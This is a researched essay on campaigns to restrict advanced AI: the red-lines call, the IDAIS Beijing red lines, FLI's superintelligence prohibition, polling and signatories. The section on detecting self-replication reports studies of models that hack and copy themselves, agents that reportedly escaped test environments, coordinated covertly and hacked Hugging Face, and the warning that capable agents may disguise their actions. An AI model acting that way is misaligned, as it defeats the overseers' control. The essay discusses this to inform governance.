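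The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, said the book's version of this stood a huge chance of starting a nuclear war, and doubted that China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. Under the draft, China would have agreed in advance not to retaliate, which partly answers the objection, but North Korea would have made no such promise. The team's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, the American and Israeli air strikes there in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. After North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, sanctions did not stop it from building them.

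The agreement would have no expiry date. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up its large groups of chips and could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once alignment researchers have years of success behind them and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The ban is therefore conditional, though they expect it could last for decades. They also admit that the political will for this does not exist, and propose to build up to the agreement in stages.

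### Who read the book and whether it changed their minds

In its first weeks, the book reached number eight among nonfiction titles on Apple Books and number two in Britain, according to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list of 5 October 2025. *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* chose it as one of the best books of the year, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books. The blogger Tim Urban wrote that it might prove to be the most important book of our time, and an endorser on Penguin's page for the British edition wanted to take it to every political and corporate leader in the world.

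Reviewers were less united. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called the book "the scariest book of the year". Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. The *Spectator* reviewer was not convinced that the end was near. Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, both recommended the book to general readers, but they had been worried about AI for years.

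It is much harder to tell whether the book persuaded people. Those who already agree with a book are more likely to buy it and rate it highly, so its sales and its 4.8 stars on Amazon can't settle this. The book clearly persuaded at least one reader, a blogger who writes as cipher. After 49 pages, he published the first part of his review, which complained that the arguments were simplistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, written after he finished the book, he still had criticisms but said it had changed his mind.

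## The September 2025 call for red lines on AI

On 22 September 2025, six days after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in New York. Its signatories were a very different group with a more modest demand. They urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

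The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a policy nonprofit called The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. According to their press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organisations signed. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Harari, as well as people from well outside AI, such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

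The text warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and loss of human control, but does not mention extinction. In *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, a forum post announcing the call, the organisers explained that using the word "extinction" would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. In its 2023 statement, CAIS had instead kept the word and left out policies.

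Some senior staff at AI companies signed the call, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. The Jakarta Post's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines'* (2025) also mentioned scientists at Microsoft. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* contrasted this with the extinction statement, which Altman and Amodei had supported, and noted that the new call was for binding rules. That difference could plausibly explain why the chief executives did not sign, though the organisers may not have asked them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is now on the list of signatories.

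### What a red line forbids

The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, limits red lines to uses and behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. A company could still train a model more powerful than GPT-4, which the pause letter would have stopped, but it would have to ensure the model did not, for example, help anyone design a biological weapon.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes between banning uses of AI and banning AI behaviours. If governments banned the use of AI to impersonate people, a fraudster who cloned somebody's voice would break the law, but the software could still do it. If they banned the behaviour, developers would have to build systems that never claimed to be human, even when a user told them to. The post calls for developers to prove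 before release that their systems meet this requirement, because a fine does little after an irreversible disaster.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) compares the red lines approach to the arms control treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as so intolerable that states should prohibit them rather than manage them.

The call answers the five comparison questions unevenly:

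1. It would restrict certain uses and behaviours, but the text names none. The website gives examples, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but the campaign does not endorse any particular list.
2. Governments must act, together.
3. The restrictions would have no time limit. The deadline of December 2026 is for reaching the agreement.
4. Nothing would end them, so each red line would be a permanent ban on something fairly narrow.
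5. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and the website suggests an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The Beijing list of 2024

The signatories could leave the red lines unspecified partly because many had already helped write some. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading scientists from China and the West. Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, started them in October 2023, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings up to 2026.

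The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, led to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to *AI Safety in China #13*, its 24 signatories included Hinton, British government officials and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They proposed five red lines:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system should not be able to copy itself, improve itself or create equally capable systems unless humans explicitly approve and help.
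- **Power seeking.** It should not act to gain undue power or influence.
- **Weapons.** It should not give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** It should not be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own.
- **Deception.** It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

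None of these mentions superintelligence, but the line on self-improvement would make it harder to build. One reader of the forum post asked why the campaign's examples left superintelligence out. The organisers replied that they had included self-improvement to catch the precursors of superintelligence. The reader objected that AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models. If the rule covered only fully autonomous improvement, a company could have an employee rubber-stamp each of the AI's decisions and hardly slow down. This objection seems right, because the line would forbid an AI system from improving itself without its developers' knowledge but would not stop a company from building superintelligence on purpose.

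However, the wording may be stricter than the signatories intended. The Beijing statement's red lines on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception restrict what an AI system is *able* to do. Taken literally, they would rule out superintelligence, which would by definition be better than any human at hacking and AI research. The signatories may only have meant what a system can do with its safeguards in place, in which case a well-guarded superintelligence would be permitted.

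The effect of the red lines also depends on the standard of proof. IDAIS wants developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The OECD post says of the makers of today's language models that "probably they cannot" do this, because nobody understands the models well enough and users keep finding ways around their safeguards. Unless regulators accepted weaker evidence, the red lines would halt most work on language models, which is more than the pause letter asked for.

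### Detecting self-replication

The OECD post describes self-replication as one of the easier red lines to define because copying is an identifiable action, whereas undue power seeking is hard to tell from ordinary efficiency. Self-replication is therefore a fairly favorable case for testing whether a regulator could enforce a red line.

The regulator would start with a definition of self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has a usable one: without human supervision, an AI agent installs a complete working copy of itself on other machines, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software that runs them. Some cases would still be awkward. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a service running, and the agent copies itself to a second machine because the first is about to shut down. This is probably a violation under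 the Beijing wording, because approval has to be explicit and the company never asked for the copy.

Next, the regulator would test the system in a sealed environment before release. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes a system's ability to replicate from its tendency to try. Its experiments showed that by May 2026 some models could break into other computers and copy themselves there. Developers have therefore already crossed the red line if it forbids the ability to replicate. If it forbids only the act, the regulator has to predict what the system will do outside the test.

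Existing tests are poor at this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in models released up to mid-2025. Only two dealt with replication, and their findings conflicted. The reviewers did not have high confidence that the results of any of the 19 studies would apply to real conditions.

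The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities robustly enough to escape human control. That July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the episode, drawing on a briefing by the UN's scientific panel on AI.

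It would have been hard to say which of the Beijing red lines the agents had crossed, so a regulator could have faced an alarming incident without a clear violation. The red line on cyberattacks applies only if the damage was serious, the one on replication applies only if the agents copied themselves, and the one on power seeking depends on what counts as undue.

After release, the regulator would have to look for copies. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control from public information, warns that a clumsy agent may leave obvious traces, but a more capable one may learn to space out its actions and look legitimate. Detection would then be least reliable for the systems that matter most. The regulator might also never see some of these systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on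 Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use.

Checking whether other countries comply is even harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to hide a violation. Inspectors can look for the large data centres that MIRI's draft treaty would control, but a copied model is harder to find because it is only a set of files.

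### Why some prefer red lines

Supporters point to treaties that worked, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, but this is a much worse example. One forum reader pointed out that the treaty had no means of verification, and that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme just after signing. The organisers replied that they knew this history and had asked for verification and enforcement because of it.

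Chinese participation is a better argument. Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, signed the Global Call, as did the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) says that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the Beijing scientists presented their red lines. The United States and China also agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Scientists cannot commit the Chinese government, but critics of the pause letter had assumed that China would have no interest.

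A narrow prohibition should also be easier to agree on and enforce. The campaign calls red lines "the lowest common denominator" among states. Rival governments have little reason to want AI systems that help terrorists make a plague, even though each may want the most capable AI for itself. One researcher told Field and colleagues that a red line was "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is transparent.

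### Why others find the call vague or weak

A forum user, habryka, objected that the call demanded red lines without specifying any: "The central question is what are the lines!" Segerie, the director of CeSIA and a lead organiser, replied that the website's list of questions and answers gave examples. But the signatories endorsed only the call itself, so nobody can tell from a signature which lines that person supports. The vagueness probably helped to build the coalition, as it had for the extinction statement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he had signed even though he disagreed with the claim that AI could "soon" far surpass humans.

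Drawing the lines might not satisfy the critics either. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers in August and September 2025, around the time of the launch, and found them split over red lines for automated AI research. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. A limit on a benchmark score, for example, is easy to check, but a system could exceed it harmlessly or be dangerous without reaching it. Another thought that red lines would block useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. Five said they preferred transparency, such as making companies report their progress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold them.

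People who fear superintelligence have a different objection. One forum reader doubted that separate bans on weapons or self-replication would restrain a system that surpassed humans as far as humans surpass animals. In October 2025, FLI called for a ban on superintelligence.

### The deadline of December 2026

At the launch, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that the call would have little effect on policy, mainly because the American government opposed international rules. This has been correct so far. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

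The subject has nevertheless become much more prominent at the UN. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches to that Assembly, up from five four years earlier, and the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines the same month (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Ressa and Bengio now co-chair the UN's scientific panel. But when the UN consulted governments and others before its July talks on AI, most groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

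In late November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The signatories' own deadline was then about five weeks away, and governments had not agreed on a list of red lines. They will almost certainly miss the deadline.

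## The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a month after the call for red lines, FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), published the same day, noted that Sam Altman had said in September that superintelligence was possible within five years.

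### One sentence and two conditions

The statement calls only for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is strong "public buy-in". A preamble by the Future of Life Institute lists fears about superintelligence, in this order: people becoming economically obsolete and powerless, losses of freedom, dignity and control, national security risks, and "even potential human extinction". The 2023 statement was solely about extinction, but a person worried only about jobs or civil liberties could comfortably sign this one.

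The sentence answers some of the five comparison questions. The ban would cover only the development of superintelligence and would have no time limit. It would last at least until both conditions were met, and "not lifted before" does not oblige anyone to lift it then. FLI did not say who must act or who would enforce the ban. The word "prohibition" suggests that governments would act, presumably many of them, since a company could move to escape a ban in one country.

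It is also unclear exactly which systems the prohibition would cover. The preamble describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the Future of Life Institute wrote "most cognitive tasks" in its press release. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was poor at persuading people might count as superintelligence under the press release but not under the preamble.

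### Who would judge the consensus and the buy-in

Many of the scientists who know the most about advanced AI work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. Counting their views toward the consensus would give the companies a say in lifting the ban, but leaving them out would exclude a lot of expertise. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate about the statement hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira that November, Tegmark wanted the judges to be independent experts with no money at stake, as they are for new medicines. Researchers could measure the consensus with a survey like the one by Vickers and colleagues on covid-19, but someone would still have to decide whom to ask.

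The words "will be done" also make the condition stricter than it may seem. Scientists might agree that a careful team could build superintelligence safely, but doubt that the leading company would be that careful with rivals close behind.

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and opposed Tegmark in the debate, thought the condition was close to self-defeating. He argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and would have to build at least big parts of it in a constrained setting, which the ban might forbid.

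Tegmark gave the example of nuclear power, where a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can build. That is a good precedent for judging safety in advance, but it depends on physics that engineers understand well, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system will behave. Mowshowitz signed the statement but doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks the most people can do is reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which leaves the scientists to agree on what level is acceptable.

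"Public buy-in" could mean the support of Americans or of the whole world. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory, argues that unless superintelligence comes about through a global consensus, everyone will share its risks but not its benefits. This is a good reason to ask everyone, though it is hard to imagine a worldwide vote. Companies could also try to create buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, remembered hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let it be built. A successful advertising campaign would presumably satisfy the condition as written.

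A reader of Mowshowitz's post on the statement asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that nothing could cleanly meet them, so the ban is in effect permanent. Commercial flying probably meets both today, since scientists and passengers trust it. But people came to trust it over decades of flights and crashes, and the ban would prevent them from gaining that kind of experience with superintelligence. The conditions can therefore be met, but meeting them would be much harder for superintelligence than it was for aircraft.

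### Aguirre's essay and the idea of tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director at the time, had worked out a fuller version of the demand in a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*. He argued that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He called systems without this combination "Tool AI". Examples include AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but does nothing else, and small language models, which can discuss any subject but are not very intelligent. Aguirre thought people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors, so he wanted governments to block systems with all three properties.

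His plan had four main parts:

- **Reporting.** Developers would report the computation behind every system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
- **Caps.** Governments would limit the total computation behind any system to 10²⁷ operations, more than any developer had used when he wrote, and would also limit how fast a system could run.
- **Liability.** Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even if they had not been negligent, and executives might face criminal charges.
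- **Licensing.** Regulators would demand more evidence of safety from more capable systems, and for the most capable they would demand it before development began.

The cap is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, so companies could have kept training larger models for some time. Like MIRI's team, Aguirre expected such a limit to become less useful over time. He thought the United States and China would each have to decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and could then agree on checks to make sure neither was cheating. Chip makers could also design chips that report their location or stop working without renewed permission.

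Aguirre's essay went further than the statement. He wanted to prevent AGI as well, since he expected it to lead to superintelligence. He allowed that people might one day choose to build an AGI they could control, but only with "deep scientific understanding" and after "meaningful global inclusive discussion". These requirements look like early versions of the statement's two conditions.

FLI kept the distinction between tools and superintelligence in its publicity. In its press release, it described the signatories as asking for controllable tools in health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development". Tegmark's examples of tools in the debate were AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars. He said countries were in two races at once, one for economic and military strength, which they could win with tools, and a "suicide race" to be the first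 to release a superintelligence they could not control.

This framing is attractive because it lets people oppose superintelligence without opposing cures for cancer. It works well for AlphaFold but much less well for chatbots, which are already general and are becoming more capable and more autonomous. Aguirre acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote, writing that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others. A company could start by making a tool and end up beyond the gate without deciding to build a superintelligence.

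### An unusual list of names

The scientists who signed included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The other signatories had less in common. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, the businessman Richard Branson, the actor Stephen Fry, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed. Journalists highlighted the odder pairings, as in O'Brien's *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025) for the Associated Press. Some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, but FLI's lists of notable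 signatories do not include the chief executives who had signed the extinction statement.

Tegmark, who had spoken to many of the first signatories, told Shapira's audience that they had quite different reasons for signing. By his account, Mullen saw any overthrow of the American government as a threat to national security, whether a foreign power or a machine was behind it. Bannon feared that workers would end up living on handouts. Some religious leaders felt they already had a god and saw superintelligence as an attempt by atheists to build one.

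The signatories also disagreed about where the ban should lead. In the press release, Bengio discussed how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that he hoped the conditions for lifting the ban would eventually be met. Moore called building superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Fry thought that superintelligence would "by definition" be beyond human understanding and control. If so, scientists could never agree that it was safe, and the ban would be close to permanent.

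The number of signatures grew quickly. AFP counted more than 700 on the day of release. Other early reports gave more than 1,000 (The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*) and more than 1,300 (Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*), presumably because the reporters checked at different times. By the evening of the release, FLI was announcing over 15,000. Mowshowitz saw 32,214 when he wrote his post, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter put the total above 50,000.

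*Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter from the end of October, gives the number of signatures as "almost 65,000" in its text. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. About nine in ten of that total had therefore arrived in the first ten days. FLI's website now dates the original press release 27 March 2026, five months too late.

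### What the poll measured

FLI released a poll with the statement to show that the public was on its side. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes an online survey of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. FLI's publicity concentrated on three results:

- 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.
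- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12% were opposed.
- 5% wanted advanced AI developed as quickly as possible.

The pollsters first described "superhuman AI" to people in terms that closely matched the statement's definition of superintelligence. The description included both enormous benefits and extreme risks, and respondents rated a list of each. 67% thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. In the description, the pollsters also told people that many researchers expected superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI rapidly, perhaps within weeks, which probably alarmed some respondents.

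The 64% combines the 30% of respondents who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34% who wanted confirmation of safety first. The first view is strong and hard to attribute to the wording. The second is an easy answer to give, since few people would choose to build something dangerous before checking it, and it does not show that these respondents would support an international ban lasting decades.

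FLI was less careful with the 5% figure. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) treats those respondents as the only supporters of the status quo, and Tegmark said in the press release that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But Bryson Gillette classed 16% of respondents as "bought in", a group that also included people who wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes. About 11% must have chosen that answer, which fairly describes what companies were already doing. Others were undecided or somewhere in between, and 16% is still far from strong public buy-in.

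Some respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever the pollsters proposed. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, the group's most popular option, so at least a few must have supported both. The 73% may therefore overstate how firmly people wanted regulation.

Bryson Gillette found that 72% of people who scored high on a quiz about what AI could already do opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. The quiz counted it as correct to believe that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who already believed these alarming claims would have scored better. The result therefore may not show that knowing more about AI makes people more cautious.

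The poll also bears on who should judge whether the scientific condition has been met. Asked who should decide how superhuman AI is developed, Americans preferred international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations to technology companies, which came fourth.

### Whether it is a ban

Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers thought it might cause extinction. But the press release's headline called for a prohibition, and Tegmark said in the release that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Another signatory described the statement in Asia Times as "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban".

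Reporters also described the proposed ban differently. Bloomberg described a ban on superintelligence that would last until companies could deploy it safely, while Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described a ban on research that could lead to it. A ban on research would affect many more people.

On a plain reading, the signatories asked for a ban with conditions. Russell was comparing the statement to the rules for medicines, which nobody calls a ban even though no company may sell a new medicine without approval. But a drug company can run a trial and apply for approval by itself. Under the statement, a company with excellent evidence would still have to wait until scientists in general agreed and the public wanted the product.

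Dean Ball read the statement as a ban. On the day of the launch he called it counterproductive and silly, and wrote that any policy specific enough to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign". In the debate with Tegmark, he argued that a law would need a definition of superintelligence, and that any workable definition would probably catch useful systems too. He gave the example of an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and was better than anybody at coding and legal reasoning. He expected one by about 2030 and did not think it would be especially dangerous. If governments banned such systems, he argued, somebody would still have to study them to find out whether they were safe. Only an approved group could do that work, and Ball thought its monopoly, perhaps in the form of "a global governmental cartel", could itself be dangerous.

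Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd, because Krishnan had also said he did not expect even AGI soon. If Krishnan was right, a ban on superintelligence would hardly affect AI companies for years.

Scott Alexander answered that people can usefully declare what they want before they know how to get it, because experts can work out a plan once the concern is common knowledge. He also doubted that a ban would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that would be worse than doing nothing. Ball conceded that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed ever building superintelligence, but that the "until proven safe" part worried him because he could not see how existing research would continue.

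This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that FLI added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban as well, which seems likely, since a permanent ban would need just as much enforcement. But Ball had noticed a real difference between the two, because only a conditional ban requires someone to run an approved project to find out when superintelligence is safe.

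Tegmark replied that people had demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to carry out. In the debate, Tegmark said the statement was deliberately vague because it was meant to create the political will for experts to draft a law.

Earlier in the debate, Tegmark had described the kind of law he wanted, which did not mention superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy an "FDA for AI", named after the American agency that approves medicines, that their systems would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. Ball remarked that this was a licensing system and not a ban, and later pointed out that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. Tegmark's proposal did differ from the statement. In its simplest version, companies would make their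 case before *launching* a system, whereas the signatories had called for a ban on *developing* superintelligence. The difference matters if a system could escape from its developers before they tried to sell it.

Ball also objected that people who feared for their jobs would use an FDA for AI to block useful systems. He predicted that many signatories would turn out to have vaguer worries than Tegmark's, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's statement in the press release was some evidence for this. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes people "slop junkies", and thought this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence.

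The two men also disagreed widely about the danger. Ball put the chance that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance that people would lose control of AI without regulation at more than 90%. Given these estimates, they would probably have disagreed about almost any costly measure, however well it was drafted.

Ball's fear of a powerful authority is reasonable, and supporters of a ban have partly conceded the point. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues describe what the prohibition could look like in practice. They admit that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though less than the present course. Aguirre thought governments could enforce common rules within their own borders, as they do under many treaties, but admitted that the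 result would look a lot like nationalising computation. Neither plan requires the unchecked global authority that Ball feared, but both would give governments much more power over computing than they have now.

### The complaint that the ban starts too late

Some signatories wanted a broader ban. One wrote in an online discussion of Mowshowitz's post that it should also cover AGI, because nobody could be sure that a project would produce AGI without going on to produce superintelligence. The signatory argued that anyone with a true AGI could make it think faster by running it on more hardware, or could run many copies at once. Another reader also wanted a statement that covered AGI but doubted that enough people would agree to it yet.

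The complaint is serious for anyone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly. If AGI could become superintelligence within months, a government that waited until superintelligence was close might have no time to act. Scher and colleagues therefore designed their treaty to halt development before any AGI could automate AI research.

FLI might not have lost much public support by including AGI in the proposed ban. In its poll, 57% opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 64% for superhuman AI. FLI might have had more trouble keeping some of the famous signatories, since a ban on AGI would have threatened AI companies' existing plans much sooner.

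### The wording in the Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI used the demand again three months later. A coalition met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026 to agree on Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which it published on 4 March. Its clause "No Superintelligence Race" repeats the 2025 sentence almost word for word, but scientists now have to agree that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", where the 2025 statement had "will be done". This condition is easier to meet, because scientists could think safe development was possible without trusting the companies to manage it. FLI may not have intended any change.

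The clause is one of 33 principles. Others would require an off switch for powerful systems, forbid AI that copies itself or resists shutdown, and deny AI legal personhood. The coalition also wanted labels on AI-generated content, safety tests for chatbots before release, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for certain harms to children. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) listed Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio and Russell among the supporters, so part of the October coalition had stayed together.

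Organisations joined them this time. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) names the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen, along with ControlAI and PauseAI. FLI was spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five American states as part of a wider campaign for AI regulation.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports on its results page that 69% of respondents to a poll about the declaration agreed that the development of superintelligence should be prohibited until both conditions were met, and 9% disagreed. The poll tested the clause more directly than the October survey had, so it is better evidence of support for the demand itself, though respondents did not have to weigh the ban against anything they might lose by it.

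It is harder to tell how much the new organisations cared about superintelligence. They agreed only with "the spirit of" the principles, and a teachers' union or a parents' group could easily have joined because of the rules on children and chatbots.

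## Which earlier signatories followed and which did not

FLI persuaded broadcasters, a retired admiral and a prince to sign its 2025 statement, but several of the most powerful people who had signed the extinction statement did not sign this one. Comparing the names on the lists shows who kept signing as the demands changed and what some of the others did instead.

### Twenty people and four statements

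In the table, "yes" means an organiser's list or a reliable report names the person as a signatory. "No" means the person had not signed when the statement came out, according to press reports or the organisers. A question mark means I have no firm evidence either way. Only employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, so a dash in the last column marks people who worked elsewhere.

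| Person | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Stuart Russell | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Emad Mostaque | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| Geoffrey Hinton | no | yes | yes | – |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | ? | yes | yes | – |
| Steve Wozniak | yes | no | yes | – |
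| Yuval Noah Harari | yes | ? | yes | – |
| Leo Gao | ? | ? | yes | yes |
| Andrew Barto | yes | yes | ? | – |
| Elon Musk | yes | no | no | ? |
| Sam Altman | no | yes | no | ? |
| Demis Hassabis | no | yes | ? | ? |
| Dario Amodei | ? | yes | no | yes |
| Mustafa Suleyman | ? | yes | no | ? |
| Bill Gates | no | yes | ? | – |
| Ilya Sutskever | no | yes | ? | yes |
| John Schulman | no | yes | ? | yes |
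| Wojciech Zaremba | no | yes | no | yes |
| Shane Legg | ? | yes | ? | yes |
| Dawn Song | ? | yes | ? | yes |

The first column is the least certain. Most of its "yes" entries come from the blog Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), which copied a list that pranksters had tampered with. But FLI has vouched for the names at the top, and Fortune separately reported that Musk, Wozniak and Mostaque had signed. The "no" entries for OpenAI's staff rely on Vice's report that nobody from the company signed, and the "no" for Gates relies on FLI's admission that his signature was fake.

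Bengio, Russell and Mostaque are the only people in the table who certainly signed all of the first three statements. Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, is the only one who certainly signed both the call for a prohibition and *Pacing the Frontier*. The last two columns were bound to differ because most of the well-known people who wanted a prohibition did not work for an AI company.

### The first fifty names on the extinction statement

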